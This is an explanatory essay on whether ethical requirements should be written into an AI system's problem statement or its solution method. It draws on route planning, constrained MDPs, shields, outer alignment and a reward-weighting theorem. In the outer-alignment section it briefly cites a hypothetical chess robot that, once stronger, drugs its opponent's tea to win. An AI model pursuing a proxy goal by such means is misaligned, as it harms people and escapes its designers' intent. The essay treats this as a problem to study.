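# Ethical Requirements in the Problem Formulation or in the Solution Method of AI Systems

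## What counts as the problem and what counts as the method

Building an AI system involves stating what the system should achieve and within what limits, then choosing or writing a procedure that finds a plan, a model or a rule of behaviour to match. An ethical requirement can enter at either point. For example, a delivery company that wants its lorries to avoid a school gate when children arrive can write that into the task it gives its route-planning software, or it can build the software so that it tends to avoid such routes. The sufficiency claim is the view that if the task statement includes the right ethical requirements, every solution to it is ethical, whatever procedure found it. Judging this claim requires precise definitions of its terms.

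A problem formulation is a statement of the task, consisting of the options, the objective that ranks them, the constraints, the data and the assumptions about the world. The problem context is the part of the formulation that describes where the solution will be used, including the people it affects and the norms that apply there. A solution is a system, plan or model that meets the formulation as written, even if the formulation differs from what its writers intended. A solution method is the algorithm, training procedure or design process that produces a candidate solution, which may not meet the formulation. An ethical requirement is a condition that a system must meet to be morally acceptable, stated in a form that someone can check.

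### A route planner and a school

In *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) use delivery routing as a running example to ask who is accountable for what an algorithm recommends. They observe that when a client asks for the "best" routes, analysts usually minimise distance or time, and much more rarely consider where the driver would like to stop for lunch. A person who plans routes by hand leaves some slack, which drivers use to adapt. An efficient optimiser removes that slack, so it can eliminate a consideration that hand planning accommodated without anyone writing it down.

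The school case is real. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *(25-073) (Beacon Road, Lansdown, Bath) (Prohibition of Motor Vehicles) Order 2026* (2026) bars motor vehicles, with some exemptions, from a stretch of Beacon Road for the sake of a primary school. The ban applies from 8:15 to 9:00 and from 15:00 to 15:45 on school days. Herefordshire Council runs a similar scheme that keeps access open for emergency services. A firm that wants a planner whose lorries comply with such a closure can put the requirement in at least four places.

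The designer can put the road closure in the problem. Any route that uses the road during the closed hours is then not an option, however much time it would save. The designer must specify the stretch of road, the hours, the days that count as term and the exempt vehicles in terms the planner's data can express. If the map data doesn't include times, the planner can only close the road all day or not at all. There may also be no permitted route. If a customer on the closed stretch insists on a delivery at 8:30, when the road is closed, the problem has no solution, and someone must decide which requirement to relax. But any algorithm that correctly solves the problem will comply with the closure, so the designer can leave the choice of algorithm to others.

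A softer version of the rule leaves the road past the school open but adds a penalty for using it. Suppose the route past the school takes 6 minutes and the detour takes 10. If the formulation adds a 3-minute penalty to any route past the school, that route scores 9 and is still chosen. If the penalty is 5 minutes, it scores 11 and the detour is chosen. The hard rule and the penalty both belong to the formulation, but the penalty only discourages using the road, so the designer has to know how the alternatives score.

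If the requirement is placed in the method, the task stays "least total time" and the programmer alters the search to skip branches that lead past the school. The lorries may avoid the school just as well as before. But the task as stated still ranks the school road first, so a colleague who later installs a faster optimiser will bring the lorries back without changing the specification. Some choices of method are hard to avoid. The known exact algorithms for building tours need time that grows exponentially with the number of stops, so, as Bellenguez and colleagues point out, analysts settle for near-optimal routes and use shortcuts drawn from their own expertise. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (2022) argues that in operational research, the mathematical study of planning and decisions, the choice of a method is not neutral with respect to the solution it computes.

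A third option is to filter the planner's output, rejecting or repairing whatever breaks the rule. Researchers who train agents by trial and error call such a filter a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a filter that lists the allowed actions in each situation and replaces the agent's choice only if it is not on the list. The designer therefore has to supply a fallback, which may be poor. A lorry that reaches the closed road at 8:20 must take another turning, even though the day's schedule assumed the shorter route. If the problem had included the closure, the optimiser could have moved that stop to 7:45.

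Finally, the firm can leave the software as it is and tell its dispatchers to look out for schools. This relies on their attention and on their authority to overrule the software. Bellenguez and colleagues see value in this approach because people who run deliveries know about exceptions and conflicts that no analyst could list beforehand. They also warn that routine use of a tool erodes that skill, and that each side may assume the other will handle a difficult case.

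### States, actions, rewards and policies

A route is a single plan, but many AI systems act repeatedly and respond to what happens. Most of the formal work on ethical problem statements concerns these systems, and the usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes an MDP as a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state.

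For the lorry, a state might combine its position, the time and the parcels still on board. The actions are the turnings it can take, the transition probabilities account for traffic, and the reward could be minus one for every minute on the road.

A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward from every state. Writing $R$ for the reward, $T$ for the transition probabilities and $V^*(s)$ for the best total that the agent can expect from state $s$, the condition is

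$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The best achievable total reward from a state is the reward for the best action now plus the best achievable total afterward, averaged over the possible next states. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy picks an action that attains the maximum in each state.

If the designer knows $R$ and $T$, a planning algorithm can calculate an optimal policy directly. If not, reinforcement learning estimates one by trying actions and observing rewards. The MDP is the same in both cases, so the MDP is the problem, an optimal policy is its solution, and planning and learning are methods. Nashed and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a power plant that sets electricity prices. If its designers allow only a high and a low price, customers will sometimes pay the high price when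 a normal one would have been best. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because the normal price is not among the available actions.

An ethical requirement can go in the reward or in a separate constraint. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the constrained version, which adds cost functions and an upper limit on each expected total cost. The agent seeks the highest reward among the policies that respect all the limits, called the feasible set. Because the limits apply to expected costs, a permitted policy can still sometimes take a costly action. *ProSh* (2025) gives a toy case in which the best permitted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, for an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.5. A classic shield would rule out that policy by blocking the costly action outright. Whether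 this counts against the shield depends on the requirement. A limit on the average number of trips past the school lets the lorry through on some mornings, but the Bath order doesn't let a non-exempt lorry through on any morning. For rules like the Bath order, Kushwaha and colleagues describe instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step.

### When the system sorts cases

Classifiers put cases into categories, and the ethical requirements on them usually concern their mistakes. Suppose a camera on the school street is meant to flag vehicles without an exemption. Of 200 vehicles in a week, 40 have no exemption. The camera flags 50 vehicles, 30 of them correctly.

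The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the classifier flags (20 of the 160 exempt vehicles, or 12.5%). The false negative rate is the share of guilty cases that it misses (10 of 40, or 25%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (30 of 50, or 60%). An exempt resident worried about a wrongful fine will care about the false positive rate, while an official deciding how many of the week's flags to believe needs the precision.

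Fairness researchers compare such figures across groups of people. The measures that Nashed and colleagues list include error rate balance, which in its usual form requires equal false positive and false negative rates, and predictive parity, which requires equal precision. A designer can make either one a constraint on which classifiers count as solutions, or leave the formulation unchanged and adjust the classifier's scores after training.

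### Marr's levels

The separation of problem from method has a well-known precedent in David Marr's work on how brains and machines see. Marr argued that nobody can understand an information-processing system by looking only at its parts. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) used the example of the Fourier transform, a mathematical operation that breaks a signal into its frequencies. One theory describes what the operation computes, but a digital computer and a laser with photographic plates carry it out with quite different algorithms.

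In *Vision* (1982), Marr settled on three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system computes it, including how it represents inputs and outputs. The third level is the hardware. Marr's example is a cash register. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, that paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and that returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition, so a cash register and a child adding with a pencil will reach the same total if neither makes a mistake.

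The cash register is about the most favourable example for the sufficiency claim because its constraints allow exactly one operation, whereas the school closure example allows thousands of routes.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies Marr's levels of analysis to moral questions to examine how much computing time they require. His first example is a diner choosing ingredients at a salad bar. Choosing every ingredient that tastes good by itself is quick, but it can combine ingredients that clash, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Finding the best combination means comparing every possible salad. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 of them, which would take about 34 years at one per second. The quick method therefore solves an easier problem than the diner's.

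Stenseke notes that applying this to ethics is awkward because a moral theory that tells an agent what is good also tells it something about how to act. He considers several ways to assign the levels. The problem could be "do what is moral", with a theory such as utilitarianism (roughly, bring about the most well-being) as the general algorithm. Or the problem could be a particular dilemma, with rival theories as rival algorithms. He objects that the description of a dilemma already favours some theories. For example, if it lists obligations but no outcomes, a theory about outcomes cannot be applied. He therefore prefers to make the theory part of the problem. The problem might then be "find the plan with the greatest total value", and the algorithm would be any computing technique that can find it.

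This assignment suits the sufficiency claim, but it doesn't settle what counts as a solution. Stenseke imagines a dilemma whose best answer is worth 100, while the best available approximation is worth only 50. If the formulation requires the maximum, the approximation is not a solution, but if it allows any answer that is good enough, someone has to decide how good, which is also a moral judgement.

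Some ethical requirements concern the process rather than the result. *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (Perrier, 2021) distinguishes ethical outcomes from ethical decision procedures, in which the computation itself must satisfy a rule. For example, "Plan the routes without using the drivers' private location data" restricts the method, but a company can still write it into the problem formulation.

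### The line depends on the level of description

None of this sets a single boundary between the problem and the method. The same reward function can be part of the problem for a learning algorithm and part of the method for a company that wants a well-behaved assistant. The algorithm is given the reward with the task and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it, while the company's engineers adjust the reward until the assistant behaves well.

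*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats this as the common situation in practice, with a designer who holds the goals and a separate agent that does the learning. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) turns the designer's side into an optimisation problem of its own. The designer starts with a class of acceptable policies and an original reward. The task is to find a new reward, close to the original, that leads the agent to adopt an acceptable policy which still does well by the original measure. The solution to the designer's problem is thus a reward function, which is the very thing that defines the agent's problem. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) the inputs to the designer's task include the learning algorithm itself. What the agent's engineer would call the method is, for the designer, a fact about the world to plan around. (A related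 approach redesigns the environment and leaves the learner as it is.)

The problem an agent is given can differ from the one its designer wants solved. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose real preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent maximises a proxy for them. Maximising the proxy perfectly solves the agent's problem but may leave the designer's unsolved.

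The same formula can belong to the problem or to the method. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a standard way to solve constrained MDPs, which subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple while the cost exceeds its limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. The multiple is then part of the method, and the limit is part of the problem. A designer who fixes the multiple in advance and drops the limit has written a different problem, the one with the penalty for passing the school.

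*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's scheme to large language models, the systems behind present-day chat assistants, and finds that the boundaries between its levels are blurred. For example, how much text a model should generate before answering seems to be a detail of the algorithm, but researchers can also pose it as an optimisation problem in its own right.

The same nesting appears in how a developer shapes such a model's behavior. The developer writes a document that describes what the assistant should help with, what it should refuse and how it should treat people. This document states the problem, and training is the method meant to solve it. Engineers may also build a second model that scores answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant to raise its scores. For that algorithm, the problem is raising the scores. For the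 company's directors, who want a product that customers trust, the document is part of the method. A claim that an ethical requirement is "in the problem" therefore has to specify which problem. A rule against dangerous medical advice that appears in the document but doesn't affect the scores is part of the developer's problem but not the algorithm's.

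## The claim that a well-posed problem makes every solution ethical

Once a designer has picked out one problem from such a nest, the sufficiency claim becomes a short statement about sets. Let $X$ be the set of candidates, for example all the routes or policies that a method could return. Let $C$ be the problem formulation, $S(C)$ the candidates that solve it, and $E$ the candidates that are ethical. The claim is

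$$S(C)\subseteq E.$$

If the claim holds, every solution in $S(C)$ is an ethical candidate regardless of the method that found it, because the formula does not include the method. An ethical candidate need not be a solution, since a safe but slow route can be ethical without solving the problem.

### Six delivery plans

Suppose a firm must choose among six plans for a morning's deliveries, and only two things matter morally. A plan is ethical if it keeps the lorry off the school street between 8:15 and 9:00 and gives the driver a break.

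| Plan | Driving time (minutes) | On the school street | Driver's break | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | at 8:30 | yes | no |
| 2 | 104 | never | no | no |
| 3 | 110 | at 10:00 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 110 | never | yes | yes |
| 5 | 112 | never | yes | yes |
| 6 | 125 | at 8:30 | no | no |

If the firm asks for the shortest driving time among the plans that obey both rules, the solutions are plans 3 and 4, and the claim holds.

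Defenders of the claim can mean something weaker or stronger than this. The difference shows when the firm replaces the two hard rules with a penalty, in minutes, for each rule that a plan breaks.

| Penalty per broken rule | Plans with the lowest score | Plans within 2 minutes of the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 12 | 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 15 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |

With a penalty of 10, plan 1 scores 110 and ties with plans 3 and 4. Some solution is ethical, but an optimiser that breaks ties at random will send the lorry past the school one time in three. With a penalty of 12, every exact solution is ethical, which is the claim as stated above. However, plan 1 is now only two minutes behind, so a planner that stops once it is within two minutes of the best score could still return it. A penalty of 15 removes that risk. Writing $S_\varepsilon(C)$ for all the candidates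 whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the strongest version is

$$S_\varepsilon(C)\subseteq E.$$

A firm that relies on approximate methods needs this version of the claim to hold. With hard rules, it holds almost automatically. If the planner enforces both rules exactly and approximates only the driving time, it can choose only among plans 3, 4 and 5, however rough that approximation is.

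The nearest idea in AI safety is outer alignment, which concerns whether the training objective is good. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, counts an objective as outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, have acceptable aims. This is the "every exact solution" version. Whether an objective is outer aligned also depends on what is in $X$. In a forum discussion, *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger agrees that outer alignment is relative to a class of models, and concedes that the class he had used, all functions, is obviously too large.

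Some researchers think the claim requires too much. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that nobody needs an objective that a smart agent could safely optimise directly, and that producing one may be harder than aligning the AI. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* adopts a weaker requirement, under which outcomes need to be good only when the actual AI maximises its reward as well as it can. This amounts to restricting $X$ to the candidates the system can reach.

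The weaker demand, that every solution the system can reach be ethical, is easier to meet, but a system that meets it now may no longer meet it after it improves. A commenter on Hubinger's post gives the example of a robot whose objective is to beat someone at chess. A weak robot makes good moves, while a stronger one might work out how to drug the opponent's tea. A designer who has checked only the solutions the system can reach must check again after every upgrade.

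### The argument in six premises

The full argument for the claim needs six premises.

1. The formulation can express the ethical requirement with the options, data and measures it contains.
2. At least one candidate satisfies the formulation.
3. The formulation is adequate: everything it admits as a solution is ethical, as long as its assumptions about the world hold.
4. Those assumptions are true, and stay true while the system is in use.
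5. The method returns a real solution to the formulation.
6. Whether a candidate is ethical does not depend on how anyone found it.

Suppose a method returns a candidate $x$. Since the method returns real solutions (premise 5), $x$ is in $S(C)$. Since the formulation is adequate and its assumptions are true (premises 3 and 4), everything in $S(C)$ is in $E$, so $x$ is ethical. Since the way someone found $x$ makes no difference (premise 6), $x$ is ethical whichever method returns it.

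That deduction does not use premises 1 and 2. A designer usually needs premise 1 to achieve adequacy. Premise 2 ensures that the problem has a solution. A problem without solutions would satisfy the claim trivially, because its solution set is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Software engineers use similar arguments. *Requirements Engineering Methods* (2012) presents a definition by Zave and Jackson, in which a solution is a specification that is consistent with the requirements and the assumptions about the domain, and that is enough, together with those assumptions, to derive the requirements. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) describes a related theory of contracts for components. A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee, and a component implements the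 contract if it meets the guarantee in every environment that satisfies the assumption. The theory treats a component as the set of behaviours it can display, so two components with the same behaviours are the same component, however they were built. Premise 6 is therefore true by definition in this theory, whereas in ethics it needs an argument.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper leaves open how developers produce the system, because the verifier checks premise 5 for each system and nobody has to trust the training method.

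The closest published version of the argument is in a forum post about machine learning, Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. Wentworth assumes that every system that does well in training also does well in use. On this assumption, a trained system that misbehaves in use must have done less than optimally in training, so the optimiser failed to optimise fully. After a debate in the comments, Wentworth restated the argument as the claim that outer alignment, no generalisation error (good performance carries over from training to use) and full optimisation together imply alignment. These three conditions correspond roughly to premises 3, 4 and 5.

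### Breaking one premise at a time

The six plans show what happens when a premise fails. In each case below, the firm starts from the formulation with two hard rules and asks for the shortest driving time.

Suppose first that the firm cannot express the school rule because its map data lacks times. If it leaves the street open, plan 1 is the solution and the claim fails. If it closes the street all day, the only solution is plan 4, which is ethical, but the firm loses plan 3, which would have done no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such substitutes as conservative, meaning sufficient for safety but not necessary. So a requirement that the formulation can't express does not always defeat the claim, if a stricter one can replace it and the loss of some harmless plans is acceptable.

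The customer who insists on an 8:30 delivery to the closed street leaves $S(C)$ empty, since only plans 1 and 6 can make it. The claim is still true, because there are no solutions that could be unethical, but the firm has no plan. In contract theory, the property that rules out this situation is consistency. *Series composition of simulation-based assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2022) calls a contract consistent if some component can implement it, and points out that not every contract is consistent.

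The formulation is inadequate if the firm forgets to include the driver's break. It then allows plans 2 to 5, and the solution is plan 2, which a better optimiser would only find more reliably.

Adding a requirement can also make an adequate formulation inadequate. With the 12-minute penalty in place of the hard rules, the only exact solutions were plans 3 and 4, both ethical. If the firm then adds a well-meant cap of 108 minutes on driving, only plans 1 and 2 satisfy it. Plan 1 has the lower score, so it becomes the only solution, and it is unethical. This can't happen with the contracts just mentioned, because any component that implements the stricter contract also implements the looser one. It can happen whenever the formulation ranks candidates, because a new constraint can exclude the previous solutions and leave a worse candidate ranked first.

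The assumptions about the world fail if the school opens at 10:00 one day and nobody updates the planner. The planner's solutions are still plans 3 and 4, but plan 3 now takes the lorry past arriving children. Because $E$ depends on the facts, the ethical plans are now 1, 4 and 5. Small errors in the assumptions also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee proved for $n$ steps holds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$, that lower bound is about 37%.

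If the planner runs out of time and returns plan 2 before checking it for breaks, the formulation is still good but the lorry follows a bad plan. If it returned plan 5 instead, the firm would have an ethical plan that isn't a solution, since two other plans are faster. When a premise fails, the result is no longer guaranteed to be ethical, though it may still be by luck.

Finally, suppose the firm found plan 4 by secretly tracking its drivers' phones. The table has no column for the tracking, and a competitor could find the same plan with a paper map. Anyone who thinks the tracking makes plan 4 wrong for the firm but not for the competitor denies that $E$ is a set of plans. A defender can reply by making each candidate a plan paired with a method, but then the formulation restricts methods too.

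### The rule "be ethical"

A critic may suspect that the argument is circular, because the claim is true by definition if the "right" ethical requirements are whichever ones make every solution ethical. The extreme case is a formulation whose only constraint is "choose an ethical plan". All its solutions are ethical whatever $E$ contains, but a dispatcher who doesn't already know what goes in the table's last column learns nothing from it. Stenseke doubts that anyone could formalise a problem as broad as "do what is moral", since solving it would take a single procedure for every possible dilemma.

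This kind of circularity is easy to introduce by accident. While revising the post on terminology, Hubinger defined aligned intent and outer alignment in terms of each other. A commenter noticed, and Hubinger rewrote one of the definitions.

To avoid the circle, the requirement must be one that somebody can check without first judging the plan morally. A clerk with a timesheet can tell whether the lorry was on the school street at 8:30, but couldn't apply "shows respect for the neighbourhood" without deciding most of the moral question. Once the requirement is checkable, a claim of adequacy can turn out to be false, as it did when the firm forgot the break. People still have to make a moral judgement, but they make it about the rule, in advance, and can test it by looking for a plan that passes and still seems wrong.

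Many specifications fall between the timesheet and "be ethical". Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications by how much safety they would provide. A pool of human judges who go by their intuitions ranks near the bottom. This is close to "be ethical" because the judges have to judge each solution anew. Logical formulas rank higher when a neural network has learned what some of their terms refer to. A computer can apply these formulas without asking anyone, but there is no readable definition that tells a person exactly what they forbid. The top-ranked specification encodes everything humans might want in all contexts, and it would be checkable and adequate if anyone could write it.

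A commenter raised a related objection to Wentworth's argument. No training environment matches the real world exactly, so if outer alignment includes good behaviour after deployment, then in practice every failure counts as a badly stated problem. Wentworth accepted that one could treat robustness as a separate condition. The six premises make a similar separation. When the lorry passes the children because the school changed its hours, the fault is a false assumption, and when the planner runs out of time, the fault is in the method. Someone who blames every bad outcome on a badly posed problem gives up these distinctions and makes the claim true only by definition.

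### Why designers want the claim to be true

If the claim holds, an inspector can judge whether the deliveries are ethical by reading the rules and assumptions, without reading the optimiser's code. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every strategy for safe AI relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* supports part of this by arguing that analysts should start from the problem and not from a favourite method. But it also warns that modelling involves many hidden hypotheses and implicit choices. Reading the rules and assumptions is therefore enough only if the analysts have written those choices down there.

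If the claim is true, engineers are also free to change algorithms, as with the route planner whose task statement includes the road closure. Researchers have proved a version of this for certain learning environments. According to the summary in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), any standard learning algorithm will do in these environments if it gets close enough to the optimum.

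The firm may not even need to understand the algorithm it uses. Stenseke explains that for many problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly even if finding one takes a very long time. A clerk can confirm in a minute that plan 4 obeys both delivery rules, without knowing whether a faster plan exists, so the firm could buy its planner from an unfamiliar vendor and still check every plan.

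Lastly, the claim makes it clear who is responsible. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) objects to letting the owner of a learning algorithm decide how much weight ethics gets against the agent's main goal, because alignment "should not be left to individual choice". If the designer of the training environment sets that weight instead, third parties can train their agents there and still obtain aligned behaviour. The designer is then responsible for the weight and for the ethical requirement behind it.

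This division of responsibility covers less than it may seem to. Whoever poses the problem can answer for the rules and the assumptions about the world, at least as of when they write them. The firm that runs the planner still has to make sure it returns real solutions. If the planner returns plan 2 from a correct formulation, the firm can't blame the people who wrote the rules.

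## An environment in which every optimal learner behaves ethically

The closest thing to a proof of the sufficiency claim comes from reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a designer can set the rewards of a learning environment so that every optimal policy in it is ethical. The paper calls this an ethical environment. Here the candidates are policies, the formulation is an MDP with such rewards, and the theorem establishes $S(C)\subseteq E$ for that MDP.

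They divide the design into two steps. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge into numbers, and ethical embedding combines those numbers with the reward for the agent's own task. The theorem is about embedding. Earlier researchers often multiplied the ethical rewards by some weight and added them to the task reward, but had no proof that the agent would behave ethically. As with the penalty for passing the school, too small a weight leaves the unethical option optimal. For example, a robot sent to buy something will steal it if the reward for speed outweighs the penalty for theft.

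### Three rewards

The designer starts with an MDP that has three reward functions instead of one. The task reward $R_0$ covers the agent's assigned job. The normative reward $R_N$ is negative when the agent breaks a norm and zero otherwise. The evaluative reward $R_E$ is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and zero otherwise. For the delivery lorry, $R_0$ could be minus one per minute on the road, $R_N$ minus ten for entering the school street during closed hours, and $R_E$ plus one for stopping to let someone cross where no rule requires it.

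Each policy then has three expected totals, $V_0$, $V_N$ and $V_E$. An ethical policy is one that reaches both the highest attainable $V_N$ and the highest attainable $V_E$. An ethical-optimal policy is an ethical policy with the highest $V_0$, so it does as well on the task as an ethical policy can. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep the two ethical rewards separate so that an agent can't make up for breaking norms by doing praiseworthy things. Otherwise, a lorry could drive through the closure and offset the penalty by stopping for ten pedestrians.

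Under this definition, an agent that breaks no norm but does not perform a praiseworthy act counts as unethical. Philosophers usually treat such acts as supererogatory, meaning good but not required, so the set $E$ is smaller than the set of morally permissible policies.

The theorem also requires that at least one ethical policy exists, a condition the paper links to the principle that "ought implies can". This is a stricter form of the earlier premise that the problem has a solution. It can fail if, for example, the designer also rewards the lorry for getting insulin to a patient quickly, and the quickest way is through the school street. Every policy that breaks no norm then earns less praise than the one that takes the school street, so no policy reaches both maxima and the theorem doesn't apply.

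### Why a large enough weight works

The embedding adds the three rewards into one:

$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E).$$

The number $w$ is the ethical weight. Theorem 1 in the paper states that if an ethical policy exists, then for some positive $w$, every optimal policy in the resulting MDP is ethical-optimal.

The proof compares policies in pairs. Let $\pi$ be an ethical-optimal policy, let $\rho$ be an unethical one, and write $G$ for the ethical total $V_N+V_E$. Since $\pi$ reaches both maxima and $\rho$ misses at least one of them, $G(\pi)$ is larger than $G(\rho)$. It follows that $\pi$ has the higher combined score whenever

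$$w > \frac{V_0(\rho)-V_0(\pi)}{G(\pi)-G(\rho)}.$$

The numerator is the task reward $\rho$ gains by being unethical, and the denominator is the ethical reward it loses. A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so one of these ratios is the largest. A weight above that ratio makes every unethical policy suboptimal. Some policy must be optimal, so the optimal ones are ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical total, so the optimal ones are those with the highest task reward.

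The argument also holds for policies that act at random. An agent that breaks a norm one time in a thousand receives a thousandth of the benefit and a thousandth of the penalty, so the ratio of benefit to penalty is the same as for an agent that always breaks it.

Without finiteness, the result can fail. Suppose a driver can exceed the speed limit by any amount $x$ in km/h, gains $x$ in task reward, and receives an ethical penalty of $x^2$. If the penalty has weight $w$, the combined score is $x - wx^2$, which is highest at $x = 1/(2w)$. A weight of 100 reduces the speeding to 0.005 km/h, but no weight reduces it to zero. If the driver could choose only whole numbers of km/h, any weight above 1 would make obeying the limit optimal.

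The paper also gives an algorithm for finding the weight. It first computes the policies that are best for some value of $w$, which form part of the convex hull. It then picks out the ethical-optimal policies among them. Finally, it solves a set of inequalities like the one above, one for each policy and state, in which $w$ is the only unknown. The first step takes nearly all the computing time.

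To run this algorithm, the designer has to know the rewards and transition probabilities and work out the ethical-optimal policy before any agent starts learning. The learner later rediscovers what the designer has already calculated.

### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a small grid world. Two agents, left and right, walk to their own destinations, and a piece of rubbish blocks the left agent's path. The left agent can move the rubbish aside, push it to a bin, or throw it at the right agent. The right agent's behaviour is fixed, so only the left agent learns.

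The left agent's task reward is 20 when it is at its destination and −1 at every other step. Throwing the rubbish at the other agent gives a normative reward of −10, and putting it in the bin gives an evaluative reward of 10. The algorithm finds three policies, each of which is best for some weight. The table lists their totals from the starting position, with the combined score $V_0 + w(V_N+V_E)$ at three weights.

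| Policy | $V_0$ | $V_N$ | $V_E$ | Score at $w=0.1$ | Score at $w=0.5$ | Score at $w=0.71$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical (throws the rubbish at the other agent) | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 3.67 | −0.33 | −2.43 |
| Regimented (breaks no norm, ignores the bin) | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Ethical (uses the bin) | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 2.29 |

The unethical and regimented policies tie when $4.67 - 10w = 2.27$, which gives $w = 0.24$. The regimented and ethical policies tie when $2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w$, which gives $w = 1.68/2.4 = 0.7$. So the unethical policy is best when $w$ is below 0.24, the regimented policy between 0.24 and 0.7, and the ethical policy above 0.7.

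Any weight above 0.24 is enough to keep the agent from breaking norms. The definition also requires the most praiseworthy behaviour, which takes a weight above 0.7, because at exactly 0.7 two policies tie and one of them ignores the bin. The 2021 paper therefore adds 0.01 and uses 0.71. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes this weight as the minimum that still guarantees ethical optimality, though strictly there is no minimum, since any weight above 0.7 works. An agent trained in that environment with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to take the rubbish to the bin on its way.

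The weight needed also depends on the rest of the formulation, including the discount factor. The totals in the table match a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.7, with the agent reaching its destination after three, four and five steps. At that rate, a reward of 10 for using the bin four steps later is worth $10 \times 0.7^4 = 2.4$ at the start, while the penalty for throwing the rubbish on the first step counts in full. The same three routes would need a weight of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 1.1 with a discount factor of 0.5.

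### Leaving the choice of algorithm to others

A designer who has already found the ethical policy could install it in the agent, but builds an environment instead so that the owner of a learning algorithm can't choose the ethical weight. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, explain that the designer doesn't know which learning algorithms third parties will use or how they will rank the objectives. Because the environment gives a single combined reward, the owner's algorithm can't separate the task part of a score from the ethical part. Mayoral-Macau calls such environments "non-manipulable".

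The word is too strong if the owner can change anything besides the algorithm. Many engineers treat the discount factor as a setting of the learner and adjust it until training goes well. Suppose an owner uses the civility environment with its weight of 0.71 but trains with a discount factor of 0.5. On the routes described above, the ethical policy scores −0.87 and the regimented policy −0.63, so a perfect learner will not put the rubbish in the bin. The theorem still holds, because changing the discount factor changes the MDP, and the weight was calculated for the original one. But to rely on the theorem, the designer has to fix the discount factor as part of the problem.

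An owner could also add a speed bonus to the combined reward, with a similar effect. The guarantee covers any algorithm that finds an optimal policy for the reward and discount factor the designer chose.

### What the theorem takes as given

The proof assumes that the ethical rewards are already correct. A later paper on environments with several agents, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023), explicitly assumes that the ethical reward function already encodes all the necessary ethical knowledge and that choosing it is not the environment designer's job. Its method changes only the rewards, not the states or actions.

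In the civility game, this assumption covers the reward for using the bin. If whoever specifies the rewards forgets it, the regimented policy reaches both ethical maxima and counts as ethical. The algorithm then returns a weight just above 0.24, and every optimal agent leaves the rubbish lying about. The proof is still valid, but it shows only that the combined reward gives priority to the ethical rewards. It does not establish that those rewards are adequate, or that rewards can express the requirement at all.

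The theorem also assumes that the MDP describes the world correctly, that it is finite, and that the agent can see the full state. A real lorry can't see round corners, and its map may be out of date. The learner must also reach an optimal policy. Q-learning does this in small problems if it tries every action often enough, but in the civility game the ethical policy scores only 0.024 higher than the best alternative at the chosen weight, so a nearly optimal learner could still behave unethically.

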